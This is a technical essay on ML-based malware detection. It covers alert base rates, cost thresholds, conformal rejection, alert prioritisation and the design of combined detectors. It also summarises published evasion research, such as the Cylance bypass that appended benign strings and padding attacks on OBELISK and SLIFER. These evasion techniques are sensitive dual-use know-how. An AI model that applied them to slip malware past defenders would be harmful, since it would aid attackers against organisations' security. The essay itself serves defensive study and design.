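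The loss of accuracy from a defence seems to depend mainly on how many attacks the defence covers. A model can resist a few known attacks with almost no loss, but Li and colleagues showed that this may help little against an attack the model has not trained on. A guarantee against every possible addition also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the model has to ignore useful evidence to provide it. Better features can reduce the resulting loss of accuracy, as they did for the Windows models, but no one in these studies eliminated it for such a broad guarantee.

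Hoffman's concern about continuous updates has held up better than his general rule. He described an antivirus vendor that retrains its model on data from many customers, including one with an important government network. A misleading pattern learned from the other customers' files could let an attacker past the government's defences. To prevent this, the vendor would have to test every new model against attacks before release, including attacks it had not used in training.

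## Setting thresholds and letting the detector abstain

To decide what the product should do with a file, the decision layer needs the classifier's score, the frequency of attacks, and the harm each kind of mistake would cause. An attacker can also change what a score means without altering the model.

### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the numbers for a small site whose logs record 1,000,000 events a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten events, so 20 of the million events are malicious. Suppose a detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of benign ones. It then produces

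- true alerts: 0.99 × 20 ≈ 20
- false alerts: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 2% of the alerts point to real attacks, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly. People who judge an alert only by the detector's accuracy commit the base-rate fallacy, because they forget how rare attacks are.

The calculation is easier to adapt when written with odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds that an event is malicious × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

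Here the odds that an event is malicious are about 1 to 50,000, and an alert from the detector multiplies them by 990. For half the alerts to be real, the multiplier would have to be about 50,000, which at 99% detection means a false positive rate of 0.002%. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since it can't exceed 100%. Axelsson calculated that at a false positive rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of alerts would be real if the detector caught every malicious event, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them.

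Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low false positive rate while catching at least half of intrusions. He also expected whoever received the alerts to learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. At a site under heavier attack, a larger share of the alerts would be real. But his argument depends only on attacks being rare, as they usually are among files and traffic.

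An alert that is probably false can still be useful. In this example, it raises the probability of an attack from 0.002% to 1.9%, almost a thousandfold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every signal takes a lot of resources, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy, which lets the operator delay a response. Another solution is to choose a response that takes few resources.

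### A threshold for each action

Let *p* be the probability that a file is malicious. Let *C*_false be the cost of acting against a benign file, and *C*_miss the loss that the action would have prevented if the file was malicious. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

- acting: (1 − *p*) × *C*_false
- not acting: *p* × *C*_miss

Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_false ÷ (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

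The right-hand side is the threshold, and it differs between actions because their costs differ. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if the file is benign | Loss prevented if it is malicious | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a copy in a sandbox | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Quarantine the attachment | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Isolate a laptop | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Take the mail server offline | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

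With these costs, an alert with a 1.9% chance of being real justifies a sandbox run but not a quarantine. A product that applies one threshold to every action will either take drastic steps too easily or skip worthwhile cheap checks.

Microsoft's cloud service blocked programs at 90%, and the Bad Rabbit ransomware scored 81.6%. If those scores were true probabilities, the rule would justify a 90% threshold only when wrongly blocking a legitimate program did nine times as much harm as letting malware run. That ratio seems too high for ransomware. But the scores may not have been true probabilities. If they weren't, the vendor would have to measure how often files with each score turn out to be malicious before using the rule.

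The same calculation can include abstention. Suppose that further analysis costs 10 units and always gives the right answer. For the quarantine decision in the table, releasing the file has an expected cost above 10 when *p* is more than about 1%, and quarantining it has an expected cost above 10 when *p* is less than 80%. The detector should therefore abstain when *p* is between about 1% and 80%. If analysis cost more than 47.5 units, abstaining would never be worthwhile, because the better immediate decision has an expected cost of at most 47.5, which it reaches when *p* is 5%.

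### What disguise does to a low score

All these thresholds require a probability that a file is malicious. A vendor can estimate it from the share of past files with the same score that were malicious, which researchers call calibration. The estimate holds for new files only if the same share is malicious at each score, and an attacker who disguises malware changes that share.

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 files, of which 1% are malicious. It gives low scores to 99% of the benign files, 1% of the ordinary malicious files and 90% of the disguised ones. The table compares a period with no disguised malware to one in which half the malware is disguised.

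| | No disguised malware | Half the malware disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files with a low score | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Malicious files with a low score | 10 | 5 plain + 450 disguised |
| Chance that a low-scoring file is malicious | 0.01% | 0.46% |
| Chance that a high-scoring file is malicious | 50% | 36% |

Both columns use the same model and false positive rate, but a low-scoring file is 45 times as likely to be malicious in the second. A low score cuts the probability of malware from 1% to about 0.01% when attackers don't disguise their files, but only roughly halves it when they do. High scores lose much less of their value as evidence, because few benign files receive them and attackers have no reason to want them for their malware.

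At 0.01%, a low-scoring file is below the 0.1% threshold for a sandbox run and the product can reasonably release it, but at 0.46% the product should run the same file in the sandbox. A low score is therefore a poor reason to exempt a file from further checks, put it on an allowlist or cancel an alert from another sensor, because the score is the evidence that the attacker has worked hardest to corrupt.

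How much worse it gets depends on what share of malware is disguised, which no vendor knows. If only 5% is disguised, the chance that a low-scoring file is malicious is about 0.06%, more than five times the calibrated value but still below the sandbox threshold. A share that low is more plausible when the attackers are ordinary criminals, who seldom optimise their files against a model, than when a capable group has targeted the company.

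### Testing whether a file resembles the training data

Abstaining on mid-range scores doesn't help with disguised malware, because a successful disguise produces a very low score. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell, separately from the verdict, when a file is unlike those the model was trained on.

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, based such a test on conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each new example with past ones. It begins with a nonconformity measure, a number for how unlike earlier examples of a class the new one is. The detector classifies a file, computes its nonconformity with the predicted class, and then calculates

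*p*-value = calibration files of that class that are at least as unusual ÷ all calibration files of that class

The detector compares each new file with calibration files, which are labelled examples kept for this purpose. Suppose the model classifies a file as benign, but only 20 of 1,000 benign calibration files are at least as unusual, giving it a *p*-value of 2%. If the threshold for benign verdicts is 5%, the detector rejects the verdict and sends the file for further analysis. This *p*-value measures how typical the file is of its predicted class, so it can't replace the probability of malice in the cost rule.

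Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, found two problems with the original Transcend. It had been tested on artificial drift, created by merging two collections of Android apps whose features differed far more than features usually do as malware evolves. That probably made drifting apps easier to spot. The method also retrained the classifier once for every training example, which on their data would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time.

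The revised system, Transcendent, has versions that need less computation. One sets aside a single group of files for calibration. Another divides the training data into ten parts, calibrates on each part in turn with a model trained on the other nine, and accepts a verdict only if a majority of the ten tests accept it. A third approximates the original method by leaving out examples in batches.

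Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 259,235 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They trained DREBIN, the linear Android classifier, on apps from 2014 and ran it on apps from each of the next 48 months without retraining. They set the rejection thresholds to maximise the F1 score while rejecting under 15% of calibration apps. The table summarises F1 over those months.

| Version | Processor time | F1 with no rejection | F1 of verdicts kept by the conformal test | F1 of verdicts kept when rejecting by the model's own probability |
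|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches left out | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| One calibration group | 12 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Vote of ten | 37 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Without rejection, DREBIN became worse than random guessing in under a year. Two of the conformal versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. Rejecting apps based on the model's own probability helped little, and in one version did slightly worse than no rejection.

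Two of the versions may have rejected some correct verdicts on benign apps. Barbero and colleagues conclude that every verdict these versions rejected would have been wrong, because the F1 score of the rejected apps was zero. That score shows that DREBIN had missed all the rejected malware, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that a model correctly passes.

Rejections also rose as the apps changed, to an average of 26 a day, or roughly a fifth of all apps. Barbero and colleagues compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Rejections from a dataset of this size fit within that capacity, but a mail provider that rejected a fifth of its attachments would need automated analysis for nearly all the rejected ones. Thresholds chosen to minimise rejections kept the rate below 10%, but more of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A rising rejection rate is also a useful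 warning that the model needs retraining.

The conformal test also worked better than rejection by probability on Windows programs. With the conformal test, a burst of unfamiliar malware in one month caused many more rejections but no extra errors. PDFs changed much less during the five weeks covered, and the model's probabilities worked far better on them than on Android apps. Conformal rejection therefore seems most valuable when inputs are changing.

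#### When the attacker imitates typical files

For a chosen error rate ε, conformal prediction guarantees a set of labels that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that new and old examples could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. Barbero and colleagues point out that malware violates this assumption, and Transcendent treats a low *p*-value as a sign of the violation. It can detect malware that has become unusual, but an attacker can aim to make malware look typical.

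DREBIN's nonconformity measure rates an app as more typical the farther it lies from the boundary between the benign and malicious sides. In the toy linear model, a malicious program with seven benign strings scores −0.3, just on the benign side, so the test might reject the verdict. Adding ten more benign strings lowers the score to −4.3. A legitimate program with five such strings, no packing and no suspicious call scores −3.0, which is closer to the boundary, so the test would rate the padded malware as the more typical benign file.

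Other measures may be harder to satisfy. The detector could, for instance, count how many of the most similar training files are malicious, and padding might not move the malware far enough from similar malware to change the count. An attacker who can alter enough features will still get past this check. Barbero and colleagues tested malware that had changed naturally over time, so their results don't show how often deliberate imitation would succeed.

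An attacker can also fill the analysts' queue with strange but harmless files that make the detector abstain, as with files that make a language model refuse. If a company can analyse 80 files a day by hand, 100 harmless ones are enough to delay its review of the real attack. Automatic checks should therefore again come before manual review.

### A recent triage system

*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) combines several reasons for abstaining. It accepts a verdict automatically only if the model's confidence is at least 90%, other measures of uncertainty and disagreement between models are low, and a conformal test passes. It sends the rest to review and marks some as high-risk or possibly belonging to a new malware family.

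Nti tested the system on three public datasets: memory measurements from Windows computers, static features of 134,435 Windows programs, and a smaller set of memory and process records. The three versions of the acceptance rule performed as follows across 152,000 pooled test samples.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted automatically | Wrong among accepted | Malware accepted as benign, share of all malware |
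|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on confidence, uncertainty and disagreement | 93.62% | 0.137% | 0.108% |
| Conformal test | 96.31% | 0.640% | 0.280% |
| Both | 93.12% | 0.136% | 0.106% |

The conformal test added almost nothing to the simple limits, and Nti reports that the selected policy produced no conformal rejections. Several of the limits also overlap, because with only two classes, a confidence of 90% automatically satisfies the limits on entropy (how evenly the model divides its probability between the classes) and on the margin between the two probabilities. The results are therefore mainly evidence for a confidence threshold combined with a check for disagreement.

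The conformal rule performed poorly on the third dataset, where it accepted every verdict and 88.42% were correct. Calling every sample malicious would have been right almost as often, because about 88% of the samples are malicious. The combined rule accepted only 60% of the verdicts, but 97.21% of those were correct. It accepted no verdict that called malware benign, so its remaining errors were false alarms.

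The threshold for unfamiliar samples also needed adjusting for each dataset. A fixed setting flagged about 5% of samples in two datasets and all 8,790 test samples in the third. After calibration, the share of samples accepted automatically across all three rose from 64.65% to 93.12%. A vendor that copied the setting from one product to another could send every file to review.

The full system has not been tested against attack, so it is unknown how many altered samples the acceptance rule would catch. Nti altered feature values to deceive individual models, and one transfer attack cut the accuracy of the main decision-tree model to 48%. The paper also gives a formula for an attack that would lower a sample's apparent risk and novelty along with its malware score, but Nti did not run it. The novelty score is of some concern because it uses the models' confidence and disagreement rather than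 the sample's own features. Malware that all the models confidently classify as benign could therefore get a low novelty score.

The error rates will not carry over directly to a mail gateway or endpoint product either. In two of the datasets, at least 40% of the samples were malware, a far higher share than such products normally handle.

### Anticipating the attacker's response

Calibration and conformal tests both start from past data. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead started from what the attacker would do next. They treated detection as a game in which the classifier and the adversary respond to each other, and looked for the classifier that performs best against the adversary's best strategy. They reported that it greatly outperformed an ordinary classifier at detecting spam.

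In the disguise example, a defender who expects half of all malware to be disguised will treat a low score as a 0.46% risk from the start, instead of learning about the problem from missed attacks. If attackers don't use disguises, the defender has given up useful evidence without any benefit, as with a monotone model.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek argued that Dalvi and colleagues were unrealistic in assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier. An assumption that only overstates the attacker's knowledge makes the defence cautious, but a game-theoretic model that is wrong about what the attacker wants or can change may lead to the wrong defence.

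#### Choosing which alerts to investigate

Later researchers applied the same idea to alerts, because a team that can investigate only some of them has to prioritize. An attacker who knows a fixed order of priority can choose an attack whose alerts the team never reaches.

Suppose the team can investigate one of two alert types each hour. An attack that triggers type A causes a loss of 6 if nobody investigates, and an attack that triggers type B causes a loss of 3. A team that always investigates A will lose 3 every time, because the attacker will use B. Now let the team choose A at random with probability *q*. The attacker's expected gains are

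- using the attack that triggers A: 6 × (1 − *q*)
- using the attack that triggers B: 3 × *q*

These both equal 2 when *q* is two thirds, so the team has cut its expected loss from 3 to 2 without doing any more work. The attacker can't exploit the probabilities even if they know them, because they can't learn each hour's choice until after the attack.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extended this game to many alert types and successive time periods. The attacker sees all the alerts and knows the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender will pick next. The software starts with one simple policy for each side. It then trains a strong response to the opponent's current mixture of policies, adds that response to the side's collection, and works out the best new mixtures. It repeats these steps until the defender has a randomised policy that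 depends on how many alerts of each type are waiting.

The test used Suricata, a signature-based network detector, on recorded traffic that included seven kinds of attack. Because the recording covered only ten ordinary computers, the false alerts were multiplied by 100, to about 92,000 every half hour. In the main comparison, the defender could investigate 1,000 of these, or roughly 1%.

Tong and colleagues report that their policy performed 50% better than dividing investigations evenly among alert types, measured by the defender's expected loss. Suricata's built-in priorities performed worst, probably because the highest-priority types produced about 48,000 false alerts every half hour. A team that followed those priorities would never have reached the lower-priority alerts, which were the only ones triggered by four of the seven attacks.

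Random selection can work even when the team investigates few alerts, because one attack may trigger several. The web attack in the experiment produced six alerts, alongside about 1,600 false alerts of the same type. If the team investigates 100 alerts of that type at random, it has a 32% chance of finding at least one of the six. The password-guessing attack produced 1,230 alerts among 7,200 false ones, so the team would almost certainly find it by investigating 100 at random.

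The policy still worked when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources, though it did about 5% worse in the Suricata test. In a second test, on credit card fraud, it usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives. These included two earlier game-theoretic methods, which were sometimes worse than an even division because they planned for only one period at a time. But one of them beat the new policy by 8% to 13% against an attacker who chose the most damaging attacks first, so a policy designed for a clever attacker can do worse than an alternative when the attacker is less sophisticated.

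These results concern attacks that the detector has already noticed. Tong and colleagues left out one kind of attack because it triggered no alerts, and prioritizing alerts can't help with such an attack. The defender also has to list the possible attacks in advance, along with the alerts and losses each would cause. The experiment based its loss values on a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, which doesn't measure how much a particular company would lose in an attack.

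#### Random checks of low-scoring files

Randomisation can also help with disguised malware that triggers no alert. A product can send a random share of low-scoring files to a sandbox or another independent analysis. If it checks 1% of them and an attacker sends 100 copies of a disguised file, there is a 63% chance that it checks at least one. If the analysis recognises the malware, the product can then block the other copies by their hash. An attacker who sends a single file to one victim has a 99% chance of avoiding the check, so random checks work better against mass attacks than against targeted ones.

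Running a second analysis on randomly chosen low-scoring files also lets the vendor estimate the probability that such a file is malicious, which is uncertain when attackers disguise malware. In a random sample of 10,000 low-scoring files, the vendor would expect one malicious file if no malware was disguised and 46 if half of it was. The count will be too low if the second analysis can be deceived as well, but it doesn't depend on the score that the attacker manipulated. The vendor can use this estimate in the cost rule to decide whether low-scoring files need more checks.

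## Combining detectors so that one error does not decide

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published a simple way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on one learned model. The researchers added text from legitimate software to malicious programs. The model then rated most of these programs harmless, and no other part of the product corrected the mistake.

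### The Cylance bypass

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance's neural network used about 7,000 features to score Windows programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). A modified copy of a well-known hacking tool scored −852, and adding text that the program never used raised its score to 999. The strongest version of the attack got 88.54% of 384 malicious files past the model. The researchers also ran some altered programs on machines with the product installed, and nothing blocked them.

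Published success rates for the Cylance bypass range from 50% to about 85%. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives over 83%. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives about 85%, along with 50% from Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, according to the warning, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that works.

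The product also had a mechanism that could override the neural network. It compared each file with a few dozen reference points for families of programs that the vendor wanted to allow or block, and a close match decided the verdict. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, presents this override as part of the attack. In Skylight Cyber's own account, however, the added text changed the main model's score. The researchers considered imitating an exempted program but thought it had little chance of working, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were extremely hard to change. The exemptions only gave them a hint about what the main model scored favourably.

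The product therefore failed in the same way as the toy linear model with its benign strings.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, objected that the bypass was not universal. It said the technique affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and the product had other layers, such as memory protection and script control. The company fixed the flaw by adding checks to the parser to detect manipulated features, changing the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removing the features that were easiest to tamper with.

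BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a testing company, to check the fix. SE Labs altered common malware using the published technique and some others, and BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product caught every variation. This is reasonable evidence that the published attack had stopped working on CylancePROTECT. But BlackBerry requested the test, and the company's summary omits the number of files tested and the false positive rate. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

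The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still deceive the detector through its remaining features. It based this view on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. Later experiments supported its view, including those in which Demetrio and colleagues added content from benign programs to malware.

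Adi Ashkenazy, one of the researchers, also expected a lasting fix to take a lot of work. He said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the vendor would have to rely much less on strings, retrain the model, and remove the override or reduce its weight.

The CERT Coordination Center advised companies to add detection at other points, such as the mail server, the web proxy or the network, and advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. How much an extra detector helps depends on how the product combines the detectors' verdicts.

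### Rules for combining verdicts

Products can combine detectors in several ways:

- Any alarm: the product treats a file as malicious if at least one detector flags it.
- Majority: more than half of the detectors have to flag it.
- Weighted score: the product adds up the detectors' scores, giving some more weight than others, and compares the total with a threshold.
- Sequential filter: the product runs the detectors in order, usually fastest first, and stops when one of them settles the case.
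- Veto: one component can overturn the others. An allowlist, for example, can release a file that every other detector has flagged.

Suppose a product has three detectors that err independently, and each misses 10% of malware and flags 0.1% of benign files. In the last row of the table, the product raises an alarm only if all three flag a file, so any one detector can prevent an alarm by not flagging it.

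| Rule | Benign files flagged | Malware missed | Malware missed when the attacker always deceives one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Majority | 0.0003% | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three must flag | Almost none | 27.1% | 100% |

Raising an alert when any of the three detectors does works best against an attacker who has beaten one of them, but it triples the false positive rate. To bring the combined rate back to 0.1%, the vendor would have to set each detector's rate to about 0.03%, and each would then miss more malware. Majority voting can prevent most false alarms, but only if the detectors rarely raise them on the same file. An unusual packed installer might well set off all three.

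If an alarm from any one detector is enough to flag a file, the product's false positive rate can't be lower than that of the detector with the most false positives. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware Detection*, ran about 2,700 public detection rules before a learned model. The rules caught 23% of the malware in one test set and 34% in a later one, but also flagged 0.96% and 0.89% of the benign files. A rule's alarm was final, so no threshold for the model could bring the combined false positive rate below those figures.

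A weighted score uses more of the available information. In the three-detector example, an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.1. A file with one alarm and two clean results therefore gets

900 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 9

The two clean results make the alarm 100 times weaker as evidence, which is correct if the errors are independent and nobody disguises malware. But if the attacker altered the file to get past those two detectors, their results are weak evidence about the file, and the multiplier should stay close to 900.

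The vendor of a sequential filter has to decide which results can end the analysis. If only an alarm can end it, the filter gives the same verdicts as the any-alarm rule and saves computing time on malware. If a low score can also end it, an attacker who deceives an early detector avoids the later ones. Misrouting a file in Gmail has a similar effect.

### When detectors fail together

The calculation that three detectors together miss only 0.1% of malware depends on their errors being independent. Suppose a share *s* of attacks defeats a feature that all the detectors rely on, and each detector misses a share *m* of the remaining attacks independently. With *n* detectors, the share of attacks that all of them miss is

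*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ

If half of attacks defeat the shared feature and *m* is 10%, three detectors together miss 50.05% of attacks. Ten detectors would still miss 50%. If only 2% of attacks defeat the feature, three detectors miss 2.1%, which is 21 times as many as they would if their errors were independent.

A vendor can check whether detectors make the same errors by running them on the same set of altered malware and counting the files that all of them miss. If two detectors each miss 20% of the files and their errors are independent, about 4% should get past both. If 18% get past both, the second detector catches only a tenth of what the first misses. The test set has to include altered files because two detectors that make different mistakes on ordinary malware can still miss the same altered files.

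Detectors are less likely to make the same error if they use different evidence. Sun and colleagues found that models of different designs can share a weakness if they rely on the same features. Two scanners that use the same parser can receive the same wrong data, and two models trained on copied labels can learn the same mistakes. A file's contents, its behaviour when it runs and the sender's history are more independent sources of evidence.

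In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) measured how much each kind of evidence contributed to a Windows malware detector. The detector ran signature rules, then two static models, then a model that analysed a record of the program's behaviour in an emulator (software that imitates Windows). It stopped at the first alarm. The researchers altered 1,000 malicious programs by adding benign content, and 388 of them got past the strongest static model. The full detector had caught all 388 before they were altered and still caught 86% of them afterwards.

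Detection of the altered files fell to 76% without the behaviour model and to 71% without the signatures. The second result surprised the researchers because signatures are supposed to be easy to evade. Some of the signatures' protection was luck, because the attack had copied pieces of other programs into the malware and some of those pieces matched a rule. Twenty files that had matched no rule before alteration matched one afterwards. But the added content also helped the attacker, because some rules apply only to files below a certain size and no longer matched the enlarged malware.

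Half of the files that got through had crashed the analysis. The detector treated files it couldn't analyse as benign, because treating them as malicious would have raised the false positive rate to 26%. A product can avoid choosing between these two policies if it can record such files as unexamined and hold them for another check.

SLIFER also raised too many false alarms for most real products. With adjusted thresholds, it caught 88% of the altered files but flagged 5% to 6% of benign files in the ordinary tests.

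### Attacks on several detectors at once

The attack on SLIFER targeted only one of its models. An attacker who knows about the others can look for a change that deceives them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports such attacks on three combinations of defences for neural networks outside malware detection. Two combinations were made of parts designed to work together, and the third was made of three independent defences. An attacker who adapted to the combination beat every one with only small changes to the input. The paper concludes that combining several weak defences does not make a strong one.

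Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, reached a more mixed conclusion for Android malware. They trained neural networks on attacks that combined several generation methods and several kinds of change to an app, then tested the networks against 26 attacks. Combining models made detection more robust when the individual models were already robust enough. Attacks that combined methods still got past the improved detectors, and noticeably reduced detection on VirusTotal. A vendor therefore can't make up for weak models by adding more of them.

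### A three-level detector under attack

In September 2026, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the parts of a combined detector. They built a system called OBELISK, with three levels modelled on what vendors have disclosed about their products:

1. Signature matching uses 236 public rules for malware and an allowlist of 2,648 hashes of Windows system files. The researchers had discarded every rule that flagged a benign training file.
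2. A decision-tree model scores the file's static features.
3. A neural network reads a report of the program's behaviour in an emulator.

In the standard version, the decision trees either block a file or send it to the emulator. The other versions use two thresholds, set by a small number δ. The trees release a file if they estimate its probability of being malware at δ or less, block it at 1 − δ or more, and otherwise send it to the emulator. The researchers tried twelve values of δ, from 0.01% to 3.7%, in each of three versions. In some versions, they also trained later levels only on the files that earlier levels had left undecided.

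| Version | Files used to train the decision trees | Reports used to train the behaviour model | Can the decision trees release a file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 | 67,611 | No |
| OBV1 | 100,212 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV2 | 79,319 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV3 | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ | Yes |

The standard version averaged at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the others. At that speed, one workstation could check at most 21,600 files a day, one at a time. Most of the delay came from benign files, which always had to pass through the emulator. Training the standard version took more than 100 hours, mainly because the emulator took about eight seconds to produce each report.

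OBV3 with the highest δ was the fastest version to train. It detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, so it seemed to save a lot of work with little loss of accuracy.

The attacks changed this assessment. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs, either by inserting content from benign software or by appending up to 1.5 KB of data. They assumed four kinds of attacker, who had

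- only a substitute for the decision-tree model,
- the substitute model and the product's signatures,
- the product's real decision-tree model, or
- both the real model and the signatures.

An attack counted as successful if any of the altered files available to that attacker got past the whole system. The standard version was the most robust in almost every case, and OBV3 was the least robust. The more parts of the product an attacker had, the more often files that deceived those parts also got past the whole system.

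In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't have the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did. A vendor should plan for the lower figure because many products store signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them.

The faster versions were less robust mainly because they let the decision trees release files. With δ at 3.7%, an attacker could avoid the emulator entirely by getting the trees' estimate below that value. The last level of this version of OBV3 was also weak. Its behaviour model had been trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Robustness was highest at intermediate values of δ, around 0.3% to 0.5%, so reducing δ did not always help. At 0.3%, OBV3 detected fewer altered files than the standard version, but the average drop was less than 10%, which makes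 this setting a plausible compromise for a product in which a four-second delay is unacceptable.

OBELISK is a better test of filtered training than the earlier study of rules because every version in OBELISK had the same rules. The earlier study found that a system trained on filtered data was more robust, which seems to contradict these results, but it compared a filtered model behind rules with an ordinary model that had no rules. The rules probably explain much of that improvement.

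The OBELISK results probably overstate how robust such a system would be against a determined attacker. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the behaviour model directly, and did not use the complete system's verdicts to improve their attacks, because waiting for the emulator each time would have taken too long. They also left out files that the system failed to analyse. In SLIFER, such failures accounted for half of the successful attacks. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any one version's detection rate.

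### Keeping added content from cancelling an alarm

In both Cylance's model and the faster versions of OBELISK, one misleading result could outweigh or replace better evidence. A weighted score has the same weakness if a detector can subtract from the total. Suppose a product blocks files with a total above 3. Its sandbox detects a program encrypting test documents and adds 4, but its static model finds a lot of benign content in the file and subtracts 5. The total is −1, so the product releases the ransomware.

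The vendor can prevent this by counting negative scores as zero:

total = max(0, *s*₁) + max(0, *s*₂) + … + max(0, *s*ₙ)

The ransomware now scores 4, and the product blocks it. An attacker who deceives one detector can remove that detector's contribution but can't reduce the contributions of the others. This applies the idea behind monotone models to whole detectors. This protection works only if the remaining evidence can exceed the threshold alone, so if the threshold were 6, the product would still release the ransomware.

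The drawback is more false alarms. A legitimate backup program may also encrypt documents, and its benign content no longer lowers the total. The vendor should exempt the backup program, using evidence that ransomware can't easily copy. This is better than raising the threshold, which would let the ransomware through again.

### Allowlists based on identity

An allowlist is safest when it identifies the whole program, for example by its exact hash, and not just something the program contains. A valid digital signature shows that a particular publisher signed the program and that the signed content has not changed since. Malware can contain all the text from a backup program without having that program's hash or its publisher's signature.

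A detection rule in the 2025 study shows the advantage. The rule had an exception for a legitimate telemetry program. When the researchers' attack copied parts of that program into malware, the exception no longer applied, and the rule flagged the malware. The copied content made these files easier to catch, whereas Cylance's model gave a better score to any file that contained it.

But exact hashes cover very few programs. Ponte and colleagues used an allowlist of Windows system files that matched 249 of the 4,162 benign files in their first test set and none of the 10,000 in the later set. The 249 matching files came from the same collection as the list, so they show only that the list worked as intended. A vendor has to add a new hash for every version of every program, and until it does, an update to a backup program can cause a false alarm.

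A signature covers new versions automatically, but it proves who signed a program, not that the program is safe. The fake recipe application, for example, was malware with a valid signature. Attackers can also steal a publisher's signing key. Some properly signed programs, such as command interpreters, will run any script they receive.

The vendor should therefore limit what an exemption does. A trusted signature can stop the static model from blocking a file while the product still monitors what the program does. For the backup program, the exemption might allow it to encrypt documents but not to switch off the endpoint agent. Confirmed evidence of malware should override the allowlist, and the vendor needs a way to withdraw an exemption quickly if a publisher's key is stolen.

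Cylance's override exempted files that resembled known programs, which covers new versions without needing a signature. Skylight Cyber thought it would be hard to imitate an exempted program closely enough to trigger the override, but did not report a systematic attempt. If a vendor uses resemblance, it is safer for a match to trigger further checks than to exempt the file.

### Testing the complete product

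The OBELISK and SLIFER results show why a vendor can't infer a product's robustness from separate tests of its models. Signatures stopped attacks aimed at another level, and low scores from the decision trees kept files from reaching the emulator. The CERT Coordination Center recommends testing machine-learning tools with public attack toolkits. Many of these toolkits alter a model's numerical inputs, so a vendor also needs attacks that produce working files and can run against the product as customers receive it.

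A vendor can test a combination of detectors by making each one in turn return its most benign result for every file, then measuring how much malware the product still catches. This simulates an attacker who has completely beaten that detector. It is stricter than switching the detector off, because a benign result may cancel an alarm or end the analysis early. The vendor should repeat the test for pairs of detectors that share features, a parser or training labels, and record the false positive rate of the same configuration on ordinary files.

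The test should also measure speed. Altered files took OBELISK longer to check, partly because they were larger and partly because more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues suggest that attackers might overload a system this way. If a mail gateway releases attachments when a time limit expires, an attacker who fills the emulator's queue can get malware delivered without deceiving the behaviour model.

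## Matching the action to confidence and consequence

The decision layer determines what a product may do by itself and what needs a person's approval. At the National Academies workshop, David Martinez proposed basing this choice on the machine's confidence and the seriousness of the consequences. The machine should decide when confidence is high and the consequences are low, as in spam filtering, and a person should decide when confidence is low and the consequences are high. For cases in between, Martinez suggested a person assisted by a machine.

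The rule is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't account for attackers manipulating the detector's confidence or for attacks that finish before a person can respond.

### Confidence, consequences and speed

After Skylight Cyber added harmless text to a hacking tool, Cylance's model gave it almost the most favourable score possible. A product following Martinez's rule might release that file without review, especially if its designers regarded delivering an attachment as routine. Designers should judge each action by the harm it would do if the verdict were wrong. Releasing a file can be the high-consequence choice, because letting ransomware through by mistake does far more harm than delaying a newsletter.

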